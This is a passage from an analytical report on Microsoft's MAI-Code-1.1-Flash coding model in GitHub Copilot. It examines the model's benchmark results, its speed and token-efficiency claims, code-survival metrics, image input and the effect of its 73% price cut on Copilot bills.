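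Microsoft's two models share much of their training data, so contamination probably affects the comparison between them less than it affects comparisons with Haiku or GPT-5.4 mini. Contamination also makes 72.6% a poor estimate of how often the model would fix an unfamiliar bug in a private repository.

Microsoft has since used other tests. In November, it averaged four benchmarks for its main comparison of MAI Code 2 with rival models, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026). These included Terminal-Bench 2.1 but not SWE-Bench Verified.

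### Independent results

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash appears to have no independent score on either benchmark. Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 table, last updated on 1 October 2026, has 76 entries, and none is a Microsoft model. Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which has entries up to September, doesn't include one either. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* also reports independent tests, but its summary of the leading models on score, cost and token use includes none from Microsoft.

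Vals AI's independent results are 43.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 54.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, both about 6 percentage points lower than Microsoft's figures for the same models. Microsoft therefore doesn't seem to have made its own model look good by running these two badly.

Microsoft trained MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in Copilot's harness, so it might lose more points than the other models in Terminus 2. Subtracting the same 6 points from its score would therefore not give an independent estimate.

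Outside tests are probably lacking because the model was available only inside Copilot at launch, while Vals AI runs models in the Terminus 2 harness. Microsoft released a compressed version for download in October, which outsiders can run in any harness. But by then Vals AI had switched from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to version 4.0 for new models, and Microsoft released successor models in November, so an independent repeat of Microsoft's Terminal-Bench result may never appear.

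## Speed, token use and code kept in live use

Microsoft AI claims that in Copilot, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash streams tokens 25% faster than its predecessor and uses 25% fewer of them to finish a task. Together, these would cut the time the model spends writing by 40%. Microsoft's benchmark figures suggest a similar saving for bug fixes in Python projects but almost none for command-line work.

Microsoft also says that developers keep more of the new model's code and return to the model more often. It has published only percentages for these gains, so a July study of the previous model is the best guide to what they mean.

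### Where the time goes

The model processes a request before producing the first token of its answer, then generates the rest. In agentic coding, the harness also takes time at each step to open files, build the program or run tests, and a faster model doesn't shorten that time. Microsoft makes claims about the generation rate and the number of tokens, but it hasn't published the time to the first token.

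In most Copilot sessions, the developer is mainly waiting for the model. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions from the first week of June 2026, covering at least 27 models. The median turn, from the developer's message to the final reply, took 63 seconds. Model calls took 85.4% of the time and tool calls 4.7%, apparently excluding time when Copilot was waiting for the developer. The median model call took 5.3 seconds and the median tool call 0.17 seconds.

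Some tool calls are far slower. Builds took 78 seconds on average and terminal commands 68 seconds, because a few ran for many minutes. *TraceLab* (2026), which covers the rival coding tools Claude Code and Codex, gives averages of about 13 seconds for a model call and 18 seconds for a tool call. The average tool call in Copilot took a similar 16.7 seconds, even though most are nearly instant, because a few slow ones raise the average about a hundredfold.

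The time for a model call includes the wait for the first token. A typical call in Copilot has 68,000 tokens of input and only 247 of output, not counting the model's reasoning. Reprocessing all that input at every step would be slow, so the service caches its earlier work. The cache usually covers about 63,000 of the input tokens. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that with effective caching, generating tokens takes up most of the model's time. The study tested Gemma and Qwen models, but the same is probably true of Microsoft's model.

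Liu and colleagues found that most of the cache was gone if the developer paused for more than ten minutes, and that it covered only 8% of the input after a switch to another model. In either case, the next reply takes longer to start, even if the model streams quickly.

### How much time the two gains would save

The time a model spends writing is:

generation time = number of tokens ÷ tokens per second

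Generating 25% fewer tokens at a 25% higher rate takes 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.60 of the original time, a 40% reduction. Even if model calls take 85.4% of a task's time and consist entirely of generation, the whole task gets only 34% shorter.

Suppose a turn takes 60 seconds, of which the model spends 40 writing and 10 processing input, and the tools take the other 10. The new model would save 16 seconds, or 27%. If the turn also included a five-minute test suite, the same 16 seconds would be only 4% of the total.

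The faster streaming probably has more to do with how Microsoft runs the model than with the model itself, since the new model is almost the same size as the old one (138 billion parameters versus 137 billion). Better server software, more processors or lighter traffic could raise the rate. Microsoft hasn't said how many tokens per second either model produces or when it measured their speeds, so users may see a different rate at busy times. The speed of the downloadable version depends instead on the user's computer.

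The token claim is ambiguous because Microsoft AI also describes the saving as "25% greater token efficiency" in the same announcement. Taken literally, that means 25% more work per token, or 20% fewer tokens for the same work (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80). Generation time would then fall by 36%. Microsoft also measured a saving of almost exactly 20% on SWE-Bench Verified, so the advertised 25% may come from that benchmark and not from everyday use.

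### Token counts on the two benchmarks

The token counts below come from Microsoft AI's model card. They must be output tokens, because the input to a single call is usually much larger than these counts. The figures per solved task are the card's averages divided by the pass rates, which is correct only if the averages include failed attempts.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified: tokens per task | Per solved task | Terminal-Bench 2.1: tokens per task | Per solved task |
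|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 8,600 | 11,800 | 17,000 | 27,000 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 10,800 | 15,100 | 14,200 | 27,500 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20,900 | 29,900 | 25,500 | 51,600 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9,400 | 13,600 | 21,900 | 36,100 |

The new model used 20% fewer tokens than its predecessor on SWE-Bench Verified but 20% more on Terminal-Bench. The extra tokens on Terminal-Bench nearly cancel out the 25% faster streaming, so generation would take 1.20 ÷ 1.25 = 0.96 of the time, a saving of 4%. Command-line work was one of the two areas Microsoft set out to improve, but developers who use the model for it may hardly notice a difference in speed.

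The extra tokens seem to have helped, since the new model also solved more of the Terminal-Bench tasks. If the averages cover all attempts, the two models used about the same number of tokens per solved task.

The card's wording is unclear on this. Microsoft AI defines the measure as the "average number of tokens used per completed task", and "completed" could mean solved or merely finished. In June, Microsoft AI wrote of the "solution tokens required to complete each task", which is no clearer.

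If the averages cover only solved tasks, the new model's average may be higher because it solved harder tasks. Suppose it solved the same 46 tasks as the old model, with the same average of 14,200 tokens, and then ten more. Those ten would have to average about 30,000 tokens each to raise the overall average to 17,000, which is plausible for tasks the old model couldn't solve.

The old model's token counts are also doubtful. In June, Microsoft AI reported that the old model used 21,600 tokens per task on the earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Compared with that figure, the new model uses 21% fewer tokens instead of 20% more.

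The SWE-Bench Verified comparison has a similar problem, because Microsoft seems to have retested Haiku in August but not MAI-Code-1-Flash. Haiku used 23% fewer tokens in the new test. If MAI-Code-1-Flash's token use had fallen by the same percentage, it would have used about 8,300 tokens, slightly fewer than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The whole 20% saving could therefore come from a change in the test.

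Changes to the harness are one possible cause. Caldwell and U (2026), in *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot*, wrote that each new generation of models tends to use more tokens per task, and that improving the harness is the best way to counter this. In July, VS Code (2026) described a test of two small changes to the harness's prompts, meant to make GPT-5.5 explore less and check its work sooner. If Microsoft's 25% compares the new model in August with the old one in June, it includes any savings from harness changes made between those months.

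The comparison with other companies' models looks better for Microsoft. The new model used 59% fewer tokens than Haiku on SWE-Bench Verified and 33% fewer on Terminal-Bench. It used 9% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-Bench Verified and 22% fewer on Terminal-Bench. These figures are approximate, because different models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

### Code survival and return visits

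Microsoft AI calls the results from live use the most important. It says code survival rose 4% and return visits 9%. Unlike benchmarks, these figures could show whether developers find the model useful in their own projects. But Microsoft hasn't published the levels before and after, the number of users, the dates or any margin of error. It also hasn't said how long code had to last to count as surviving, or how soon a user had to come back.

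The size of the gains is also uncertain, because they could be relative or in percentage points. If users kept 80% of the old model's code, a 4% gain would raise that to 83.2% if relative, or 84% if in percentage points.

Chance is probably not the main worry, because Copilot has so many users. Suppose 40% of users came back to the old model and 43.6% to the new one, a relative gain of 9%. With only 1,500 users in each group, that difference would be about two standard errors.

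How Microsoft chose the groups matters more. It published the figures with the release, so they probably come from a trial with a limited number of users. If those users volunteered to try a new model, they may have been keener than most. If Microsoft compared two different periods, improvements to the harness may have contributed to the difference. Assigning users to the two models at random would avoid both problems, but Microsoft hasn't said whether it did so.

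How much code developers keep is also an imperfect measure of its quality. A developer who doesn't check the model's code may keep all of it, including the bugs, and developers delete good code when plans change. Return visits are even harder to interpret, since people may come back because the model helped them or because its last fix didn't work.

### The July study of MAI-Code-1-Flash

The Visual Studio Code team explained how it measures such things in its July study of the previous model. It compared five models using data from developers who had picked one of them in Copilot Chat between 2 June and 24 July 2026. It defined its measures as follows:

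- **Code survival rate:** the share of AI-generated code still present after 10 minutes of active editing.
- **Commit survival rate:** the share still present when the developer commits the code, meaning saves it to the project's history.
- **Accept rate:** the share of the model's suggestions that the developer accepts.
- **Tokens per turn:** the median number of tokens the model generates in one exchange.
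- **Turns per commit:** the median number of exchanges before the developer commits.

Ten minutes is a short time. Code can pass this test and still fail in review the next day. The team published only differences from MAI-Code-1-Flash, not the actual rates:

| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K2.7 Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code survival | −2% | −3% | +3% | +4% |
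| Commit survival | −8% | −8% | +3% | +6% |
| Accept rate | −10% | −7% | +4% | −6% |
| Tokens per turn | −10% | +7% | +67% | +94% |
| Turns per commit | +28% | +17% | +17% | +11% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's code was kept 3% more often, but the model generated 67% more tokens per turn and developers needed 17% more turns to reach a commit. Luna therefore generated roughly twice as many tokens per commit (1.67 × 1.17 = 1.95). By the same method, Haiku generated about 15% more tokens per commit than MAI-Code-1-Flash, although it generated fewer per turn. These are rough estimates, since multiplying two medians doesn't give the exact median of the total.

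The differences in code survival are small, so MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's 4% gain would put it about level with Luna and Kimi K2.7 Code if Microsoft measured survival in the same way. That would be impressive for a small model, but nobody has published a direct comparison.

The study also shows how poorly benchmark token counts can predict everyday use. In Microsoft's June tests on SWE-Bench Verified, Haiku used two and a half times as many tokens as MAI-Code-1-Flash, but in live use it generated 10% fewer per turn. Many everyday requests are probably much simpler than a benchmark problem, which leaves less room to save tokens.

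Developers chose the models themselves, which weakens this comparison. If they used MAI-Code-1-Flash to rename variables and gave Luna their hardest bugs, Luna would need more tokens and turns even if it was the better model for both jobs. Developers might also keep its code less often than they would on easier work.

### The test through auto model selection

The team dealt with this problem by running a second comparison through auto model selection, where GitHub picks the model. According to GitHub's *Getting more from each token*, this setting aims to choose a model that fits the work, but a fair test has to assign models at random. The team called its comparison an A/B test, which implies random assignment.

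Random assignment makes the test stronger evidence. Hard tasks and enthusiastic users should be spread evenly across the groups, so any remaining difference should come from the model or from chance. These are the results, again as differences from MAI-Code-1-Flash:

| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by users | −5% | No significant difference |
| Users returning within 2 days | −11% | −6% |
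| Users returning within 4 days | −37% | −13% |
| Total tokens | +11% | +13% |

MAI-Code-1-Flash did better on return visits and used fewer tokens than either rival. The return-visit gap with Haiku grew from 11% after two days to 37% after four. That increase is hard to explain, and the team gave no sample sizes or margins of error that might help.

The team reported no code survival or commit figures from this test, so the evidence that developers kept more of the model's code comes only from the weaker comparison. The test also left out Luna and Kimi K2.7 Code, the two models whose code had survived more often.

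The team's summary says users were 11% more likely to return with MAI-Code-1-Flash than with Haiku. This is slightly wrong, because if Haiku's rate was 11% lower, MAI-Code-1-Flash's was about 12% higher. The difference matters little here, but the same kind of error could have turned a 20% token saving into 25% in the August announcement.

All these results are for the June model. They make it plausible that a small Microsoft model can compete with similar models in Copilot, but they don't show that the August version is better than the June one. Microsoft's 9% gain in return visits may come from a similar test of the two versions. If so, publishing the details would make the figure much more convincing.

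### Measuring speed and kept code on one's own repository

Developers can no longer repeat Microsoft's comparison in Copilot, because GitHub scheduled the old model's removal for 10 September. Until 18 December, they can compare MAI-Code-1.1-Flash with its successors or another company's model. The method below works for any two models.

1. Choose at least 20 finished tasks from the repository's history that have tests, and restore the code as it was before each fix. Delete the later history so that the model can't look up the answer.
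2. Pick the model by hand, which requires a paid Copilot plan, and start a new session for each attempt. Keep the instructions, tools and settings the same. Alternate between the models so that each runs at both busy and quiet times.
3. Record the time until the first text appears, the total time and the time spent running commands. Record the number of output tokens too, if the software shows it.
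4. Run the tests and read the code. Try each task at least three times with each model.
5. Add up the time and tokens for all attempts, including failures, and divide by the number of successes.

The last step can reverse the ranking. A model that takes two minutes per attempt and succeeds half the time needs four minutes per success on average, while one that takes three minutes and succeeds 90% of the time needs about 3.3.

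GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports a similar result for a tool that shortens the output of commands before the model reads it. On average, tasks took longer and used more tokens with the tool, because the model sometimes had to reopen the full output or run the command again to find missing details.

Measuring kept code requires real work, because nobody goes on editing the answer to an old task. For each new task, the developer can toss a coin to pick the model, which prevents the harder tasks from all going to one of them. The developer then saves the model's accepted changes as a separate commit. Two weeks later, Git's `blame` command shows which lines of the current code come from that commit:

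code survival = lines still present ÷ lines the model added

If the model added 120 lines and 90 remain, survival is 75%. The `-w` option ignores changes in spacing, so reformatted code doesn't count as lost. Recording bugs in the surviving lines is also useful, since a high survival rate may only mean that nobody has looked at the code.

A test like this can detect a large difference in speed, but not a 4% difference in code survival. If survival typically varies by 30 percentage points from task to task, 50 tasks per model give a standard error of about 6 points for the difference. A team could pool its results for a more precise estimate.

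It helps to test both on benchmarks and in live use, as GitHub does when it changes the harness. When GitHub stopped numbering every line of the files that the model reads, costs fell by about 5% on benchmarks but only about 3% in live use. When it shortened a prompt, its first live experiment showed that Copilot had started running independent agents one after another instead of at the same time, a fault that had not shown up in the benchmarks.

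GitHub set up a public discussion thread for feedback on MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Developers' comments there can suggest specific faults to test for, but they are a poor guide to how common those faults are, because people with a complaint are more likely to post.

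## Using screenshots and designs as input

Developers can give MAI-Code-1.1-Flash a screenshot, a diagram or an interface design and ask for code or an explanation. Its predecessor accepted only text. In Microsoft's own test of building web apps from screenshots, the model passed 42% of the tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 mini, and used far fewer tokens. In the only public test, which involves building complete websites, it scored 11.5 out of 100, and the two rival models had similarly low scores.

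Microsoft AI's cloud catalogue lists "screenshots, diagrams, designs" as things the model understands, and gives a limit of 64,000 tokens of text for the model's answers. GitHub called the new ability "native vision support" and referred readers to Microsoft's announcement for details, but the announcement doesn't mention images. All the published test results are for web pages and web apps, so there is no evidence of how well the model reads diagrams or screenshots of error messages.

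### How a language model reads an image

A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers before processing it, and it needs images in the same form. *Mobile VLMs*, a tutorial on small models that read images, describes the usual design. A separate network, the encoder, turns the image into lists of numbers that describe its parts. A much smaller component, the projector, converts these into lists of the length the language model expects, for example from 1,152 numbers to 4,096. The language model then processes them together with the text of the request.

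*MiniCPM-V-4.6 — Core AI* reports that MiniCPM-V-4.6, a small model that runs on phones, uses 64 tokens for each 448-pixel-wide slice of an image. If the slices are square, each token covers 56 × 56 pixels, about the size of an icon, so thin borders and small print can easily get lost. A screenshot of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels would need 15 such slices, or 960 tokens.

Some software lets the user choose how many tokens an image gets. Liquid AI, which makes small models for local use, says that its models run faster with a lower limit but pick up less detail. Cropping a screenshot to the relevant part often helps, because the tokens then all go to that part.

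Microsoft hasn't described the image component of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The model has about 1 billion more parameters than its predecessor, which would leave room for an image encoder, but Microsoft hasn't said what the extra parameters do. Microsoft AI says it added images in the later stages of training to teach the model to write code from images and understand user interfaces. It used fewer than 1 million images, which is a small number for teaching a model to see from scratch, so Microsoft may have started with a pretrained encoder.

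### The published results

These are the scores and average token counts in Microsoft AI's model card:

| Test | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2WebApp (internal, text input) | 74.1%, 17,100 tokens | 11.5%, 60,000 tokens | 58.3%, 36,400 tokens |
| ScreenShot2WebApp (internal, image input) | 42.1%, 10,500 tokens | 10.0%, 33,900 tokens | 39.3%, 26,600 tokens |
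| Vision2Web Level 3 (public, image and text input) | 11.5%, 15,100 tokens | 13.7%, 36,500 tokens | 10.1%, 3,700 tokens |

Text2WebApp is listed under the heading "Enabling vision capabilities", but its tasks start from a written description. The model's best score, which comes from this test, is therefore evidence that it can build web apps but not that it can read images.

Microsoft hasn't published the tasks in its two internal tests, the number of tasks, or how it decides whether an app passes. On ScreenShot2WebApp, the new model leads GPT-5.4 mini by 2.8 percentage points. By the method used above for the coding benchmarks, the test would need about 2,500 tasks for that lead to reach two standard errors, so the two models are probably about equally accurate. The new model used 61% fewer tokens, however.

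The new model's training may also give it an advantage on these tests. The data summary lists a synthetic dataset called "UI Tasks", which Microsoft may have designed for similar work.

Microsoft does not explain why Haiku scores so low on the internal tests, where it fails nearly nine out of ten tasks. The result is surprising because Haiku has the highest score of the three models on Vision2Web, which seems to be the hardest of the three tests. In June, Microsoft AI also reported nearly equal scores for Haiku (36.6%) and MAI-Code-1-Flash (36.4%) on Artifacts Bench, a test of visual coding.

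A technical problem in Copilot's harness, such as apps that didn't start, might explain these scores. Haiku averaged exactly 60,000 tokens on Text2WebApp, which might mean that nearly every attempt hit a limit, but could be a coincidence. Until Microsoft explains the scores, they are a poor reason to choose its model over Haiku.

### What Vision2Web measures

He, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision2Web*, describe a benchmark of 193 tasks based on real websites. It has three levels:

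- **Level 1, static pages (100 tasks):** The model gets three images of the same page, as it should look on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone. It must build one page that matches all three.
- **Level 2, interactive sites (66 tasks):** The model gets about six images and a description of how the pages connect. It must build the pages with working menus and links.
- **Level 3, full-stack websites (27 tasks):** The model gets eight or nine images on average and a requirements document of about 4,300 tokens. It must build the whole site, including the server and database.

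Microsoft has published results only for Level 3. One Level 3 task is to build a discussion forum for Airbnb hosts where users can log in with a phone number, write posts, reply to them and filter them by tag. The model must also fill the site with realistic made-up data and write a script that starts it.

Two AI systems do the grading. The first clicks and types on the finished site, following test steps that people helped to write. The functional score is the share of checks that the site passes. The second compares each page with the original image, block by block, and scores each block from 0 to 1. A slightly misaligned block gets 0.75, and a missing block gets 0. The visual score is the average.

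To test the graders, He and colleagues compared their judgments with people's. The first grader agreed with human reviewers on 218 of 250 checks, or 87%. The second grader's page rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with people's rankings, somewhat lower than the 0.78 between people.

Microsoft calls its Vision2Web figures pass rates, but 11.5% and 13.7% can't be the share of websites that worked in a single run, because three successes out of 27 would be 11.1% and four would be 14.8%. The figures are probably either the functional score or its average with the visual score, which the Vision2Web paper also reports. If 11.5% is the functional score, the new model's websites passed about one check in nine.

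Haiku's 2.2-point lead over the new model means little because, if each website counts equally, a single site can add up to 3.7 points to a model's score. That is more than the gap between the best and worst of the three models. The harness can affect scores far more, as on Terminal-Bench. He et al. found that GPT-5 averaged 34.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness, but 16.5 in Claude Code.

The token counts also suggest that the models often stopped early. At ten tokens per line, GPT-5.4 mini's 3,700 tokens are enough for about 370 lines of code, which is very little for a website with a server and a database. The new model's 15,100 tokens are enough for about 1,500 lines.

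Larger models have done much better on Level 3. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 48.0 in OpenHands, with a functional score of 57.6. Microsoft's figures aren't strictly comparable, because it used a different harness and may have used different graders. According to the *Vision2Web* project page, the official graders change from season to season, and Microsoft hasn't said which ones it used. Even so, a score of 11.5 is a good reason not to ask MAI-Code-1.1-Flash for a whole website in one go.

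### From a screenshot of a form to a working page

A single form is a more realistic job for a small model. Suppose a swimming club wants to rebuild the registration form on its old website. Its screenshot of the form is 1,280 pixels wide and shows the club's logo, fields for a child's name and date of birth, a field for a parent's email address, a closed menu of lesson times, and a blue "Register" button.

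GitHub's *Copilot vision is generally available* (2026) explains how to attach an image. In Visual Studio Code, developers can paste it into the chat, drag it there or right-click to attach it. On GitHub's website, they attach it in the chat, and in the command-line tool, they give the path to the file. Copilot accepts JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP images on all plans. It also accepts PDFs, but Microsoft lists only text and images as input for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

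GitHub keeps attachments from Business and Enterprise customers for about 24 hours. It is safest to fill in a form with made-up details before taking a screenshot of it.

The image leaves out much of what the model needs to know. It doesn't show the options in the closed menu, which fields are required, what the button does or how the page should look on a phone. The developer has to supply these in writing, for example:

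> Rebuild the form in the attached screenshot as a page in this project, using the existing form components. The screenshot is 1,280 pixels wide. Copy all the text exactly, and list anything you can't read instead of guessing. Use `club-logo.svg` for the logo. The lesson times are Monday 16:00, Wednesday 17:00 and Saturday 9:30. All fields are required, and the child must be at least 4 years old. "Register" should save the entry in the `registrations` table and show "Thank you for registering." If a field is empty or invalid, show a message next to it and keep what the user has typed. On screens narrower than 600 pixels, make the fields full width. Add tests for a valid entry, a missing email address and a child aged 3.

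Naming the logo file helps. He and colleagues found that models rely heavily on file names and often use the wrong image when the names are unclear.

The developer can then compare the result with the original:

1. Open the new page at a width of 1,280 pixels, take a screenshot and lay it over the original at half transparency. Anything out of place shows up as a double edge.
2. Read every label, button and menu option against the original and the written request.
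3. Narrow the window to less than 600 pixels and check that nothing overlaps or disappears.
4. Fill in everything except the email address and press "Register". The page should show an error and keep the other entries.
5. Add the email address and press the button again. The database should now contain exactly one new entry, with the right details.
6. Send the model a screenshot of the new page together with a list of specific differences, such as "the button should be 40 pixels lower".

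Steps 4 and 5 are based on a test in Vision2Web, where the grader submits a forum post with no content and checks that the site rejects it. The grader then adds the content, resubmits the post and checks that the published text matches what it entered.

### Errors to look for

Microsoft hasn't documented any specific errors that MAI-Code-1.1-Flash makes with images. Its card only warns that the model's text and code may be inaccurate or incomplete. He and colleagues did find common errors in other models that build websites from images:

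- **Wrong layout:** Parts of the page are misaligned or have the wrong size or color. This often happens with rows of similar items.
- **Wrong pictures:** The page uses the wrong logo or icon.
- **Poor phone version:** Even the best models' scores were 10% to 20% lower on tablet and phone layouts than on desktop ones.
- **Controls that do nothing:** Buttons don't respond and links lead nowhere. Pages after the first one tend to be worse.
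- **Data that isn't saved:** The form shows a success message, but the entry never reaches the database.
- **Missing special cases:** The form works with ordinary entries but accepts an empty field or an impossible date.

Forms were a weak point even for much larger models. GPT-5 passed 57% of the checks on forms in the full-stack tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 49%.

Invented text is another risk, though He and colleagues don't list it as a separate type of failure. Their visual grader does deduct points for text that differs from the original. A model that can't read a blurred label may write a plausible one instead, and a wrong price or deadline is harder to spot than a misaligned button.

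### How Copilot bills images

An image probably costs very little. GitHub's *How model pricing works* defines input tokens as whatever Copilot sends to the model, and the price list has separate image rates only for models that generate images, which MAI-Code-1.1-Flash doesn't. Its image input should therefore be billed at the ordinary input rate, but GitHub doesn't say how many tokens a screenshot uses.

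If a screenshot took 960 tokens, as in the MiniCPM-V-4.6 example, it would cost about a fiftieth of a cent at the input price of $0.20 per million tokens. The image normally stays in the conversation, so Copilot would charge for it again at each later step, usually at the lower rate for cached input. Even over 30 steps, the total would be less than a tenth of a cent. The code the model writes would cost more, about 1.3 cents at the ScreenShot2WebApp average of 10,500 tokens.

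## What the price cut is worth on a bill

Microsoft cut the list prices per million tokens by 73%. Copilot subscriptions include a monthly allowance, so the cut saves money only for people who would otherwise exceed it or buy a bigger plan. Everyone else gets more use from the same subscription.

### The old and new prices

Cached input, the text that the model has already processed in the session, costs a tenth as much as new input. These are the prices per million tokens in GitHub's June list and its November list:

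| Type of token | MAI-Code-1-Flash | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.75 | $0.20 | 73.3% |
| Cached input | $0.075 | $0.02 | 73.3% |
| Output | $4.50 | $1.20 | 73.3% |

The new prices are 26.7% of the old ones. GitHub rounds the cut to 73%, and Microsoft AI rounds the new prices to "a quarter of the cost". A budget that assumed a quarter would be about 6% too low.

These three prices are all a user needs to work out the cost of a session. Several other companies' models in Copilot also have a charge for storing text in the cache or a higher rate for long contexts, but Microsoft's model has neither.

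### Microsoft's explanation for the cut

Microsoft AI attributes the price cut to "better training and serving efficiency" (serving means running the model for users). It says this came from optimizing the model for real-world use in its many training environments. Such training could explain why the model needs fewer tokens for a task, but not why each token is cheaper, because the model is nearly the same size as its predecessor and should need about as much computation per token.

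Faster streaming might explain part of the cut. If the same processors now generate 25% more tokens per second in total, each token costs 20% less to produce. The rest of the cut would have to come from a smaller profit margin or from other improvements that Microsoft hasn't described. Microsoft hasn't published the cost of running either model, so outsiders can't tell whether the old price included a large profit or the new one is below cost.

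Competition may also have played a part. The cut is the same for all three types of token, although an engineering improvement would probably reduce the cost of some more than others. The prices also exactly match those of an OpenAI model in both lists, GPT-5.4 mini in June and GPT-5.6 Luna in November. Microsoft's prices are poor evidence of its costs if it sets them to match its rivals'.

### How Copilot has charged since June

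Before June 2026, a quick question and a session of several hours could cost a Copilot user the same. GitHub (2026) announced in April that it would end this pricing because it had been absorbing much of the rising cost of long sessions. Since 1 June, Copilot has priced the tokens in each session at the model's list prices and converted the total into AI credits worth $0.01 each. The credits come out of the plan's monthly allowance first.

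The allowances for individuals below come from GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*. The allowances for organizations come from *Copilot AI Credits*, the Indiana Office of Technology's guide for state agencies.

| Plan | Monthly price | Credits per month |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | $10 | 1,500 |
| Copilot Pro+ | $39 | 7,000 |
| Copilot Max | $100 | 20,000 |
| Copilot Business | $19 per user | 1,900 per user |
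| Copilot Enterprise | $39 per user | 3,900 per user |

Business and Enterprise customers share their credits across the organization. On every plan, unused credits expire at the end of the month. Customers who run out can buy more at the list price, up to a budget they set. GitHub advises customers who want no extra charges to set the budget to $0 and turn on the option to stop usage at the limit. Copilot no longer switches users to a cheaper model when their allowance runs out.

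The price cut doesn't affect code completions, the suggestions that appear as a developer types, because they use no credits. Its effect on Copilot's code reviews is unknown, since Copilot chooses the model for those and doesn't disclose it.

GitHub could also offset some of the saving by giving subscribers fewer credits. A third of the Pro credits and half of the Max credits are a "flex allotment", which GitHub says it may adjust as model prices and efficiency change. Without it, a Pro subscriber would have 1,000 credits instead of 1,500.

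### The cost of one session

Suppose a developer asks Copilot to fix a bug, and the harness calls the model nine times. Each call adds about 8,900 tokens of new text, such as a file or a test result, and sends all the earlier text again. In total, the session uses 80,000 tokens of new input, 320,000 of cached input and 20,000 of output. The last column is based on Microsoft's claim that the model writes 25% fewer tokens, although the evidence for that saving is mixed.

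| Part of the session | Old prices | New prices | New prices, 25% less output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.0600 | $0.0160 | $0.0160 |
| Cached input | $0.0240 | $0.0064 | $0.0064 |
| Output | $0.0900 | $0.0240 | $0.0180 |
| **Total** | **$0.1740** | **$0.0464** | **$0.0404** |
| AI credits | 17.4 | 4.64 | 4.04 |

The price cut alone reduces the cost by 73%, and the shorter output brings the reduction to 77%. Writing 25% less lowers the bill at the new prices by only 13%, because output makes up about half of it. The bill would fall by 25% only if input also shrank by 25%, for example because the model opened fewer files.

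Input can make up a much larger share of the bill than this. At the new prices, the typical Copilot call in Liu and colleagues' study would cost about a quarter of a cent, and output, not counting the model's reasoning, would account for only 12% of that. Telling the model which file to open may therefore save more than asking for a shorter answer.

The Indiana Office of Technology assumes that a typical chat exchange has 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. An exchange of that size would have cost 0.6 credits with the old model and costs 0.16 with the new one, so the Pro allowance now covers more than 9,000 such exchanges a month.

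### The monthly bill

The next table shows what a Pro subscriber would pay each month, including the $10 subscription, if every session were like the nine-call example.

| Sessions per month | Old prices | New prices |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 200 | $29.80 | $10.00 |
| 400 | $64.60 | $13.56 |

The developer with 50 sessions saves nothing, because those sessions fit within the allowance even at the old prices. The one with 200 sessions no longer pays for extra use. For the one with 400 sessions, the Pro+ plan would have been the better choice at the old prices, since its 7,000 credits just cover that use for $39. Compared with that plan, the saving is about $25 a month.

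Subscribers on paid plans also get a 10% discount when they use auto model selection. The example session would then cost about 4.2 credits, but only if GitHub picked this model.

### Annual subscribers

People who had an annual Pro or Pro+ plan in June can stay on the older system until the plan ends. Their allowance is counted in premium requests, regardless of how many tokens they use. Each request to MAI-Code-1.1-Flash uses 0.25 of a premium request. According to GitHub's *Model multipliers for annual plans*, the predecessor used 0.33, a promotional rate.

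The new model is therefore only 24% cheaper for these subscribers, not 73%. An allowance of 100 premium requests covers 400 requests to the new model, compared with 303 to the old one. Shorter answers don't save these subscribers money, but a long session costs no more than a quick question, so people who mostly run long sessions may want to keep the annual plan while they can.

When the plan ends, GitHub moves the subscriber to Copilot Free. Subscribers can also leave the plan early and either take a partial refund or switch to a monthly plan with credit for the remaining time, according to GitHub's *What changed with billing*.

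### How the bill can still grow

A break of more than ten minutes makes a session more expensive, because most of the cache is gone by then. If the developer in the example goes to lunch before the ninth call, Copilot has to send about 71,000 tokens at the full input price. That adds 1.3 credits, or 28% of the session's cost. If caching failed throughout, the session would cost 10.4 credits, more than twice its cost when caching works.

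A session's cost grows faster than its number of calls, because every call resends all the earlier text. With 27 calls instead of nine, and the same amount of new text and output per call, the session would cost 18.2 credits. That is almost four times as much for three times as many calls, and more than the nine-call session cost at the old prices. Starting a new session for each unrelated task keeps the resent text short.

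Failed attempts add to the bill in the same way. Four attempts at the new prices cost 18.6 credits, slightly more than the 17.4 credits that one attempt cost at the old prices.

People may also use the model more because it is cheap. A developer who runs 3.75 times as many sessions uses as many credits as before the cut. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) promotes the company's November models as cheap enough to run agents around the clock. An agent that ran the example session every ten minutes for 30 days would use about 20,000 credits, the entire allowance of the $100 Max plan.

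Organizations can guard against this with budgets for the whole company, a department or a single user. Copilot also has session limits that cap the spending on an agent's task.

### The cost of a solved task

The price of an attempt is a poor guide to value if many attempts fail or need repair. A better measure is:

cost per solved task = (model charges for all attempts + cost of human checking and correction) ÷ number of tasks solved

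On SWE-Bench Verified, the output for each solved task costs 1.4 cents with the new model, 79% less than the 6.8 cents it cost with the old one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it costs 3.2 cents, 74% less than the previous 12.4 cents. These figures give only a rough idea of the saving, because they rely on doubtful token counts for the old model and leave out human time. They also exclude input, for which Microsoft AI has not published token counts.

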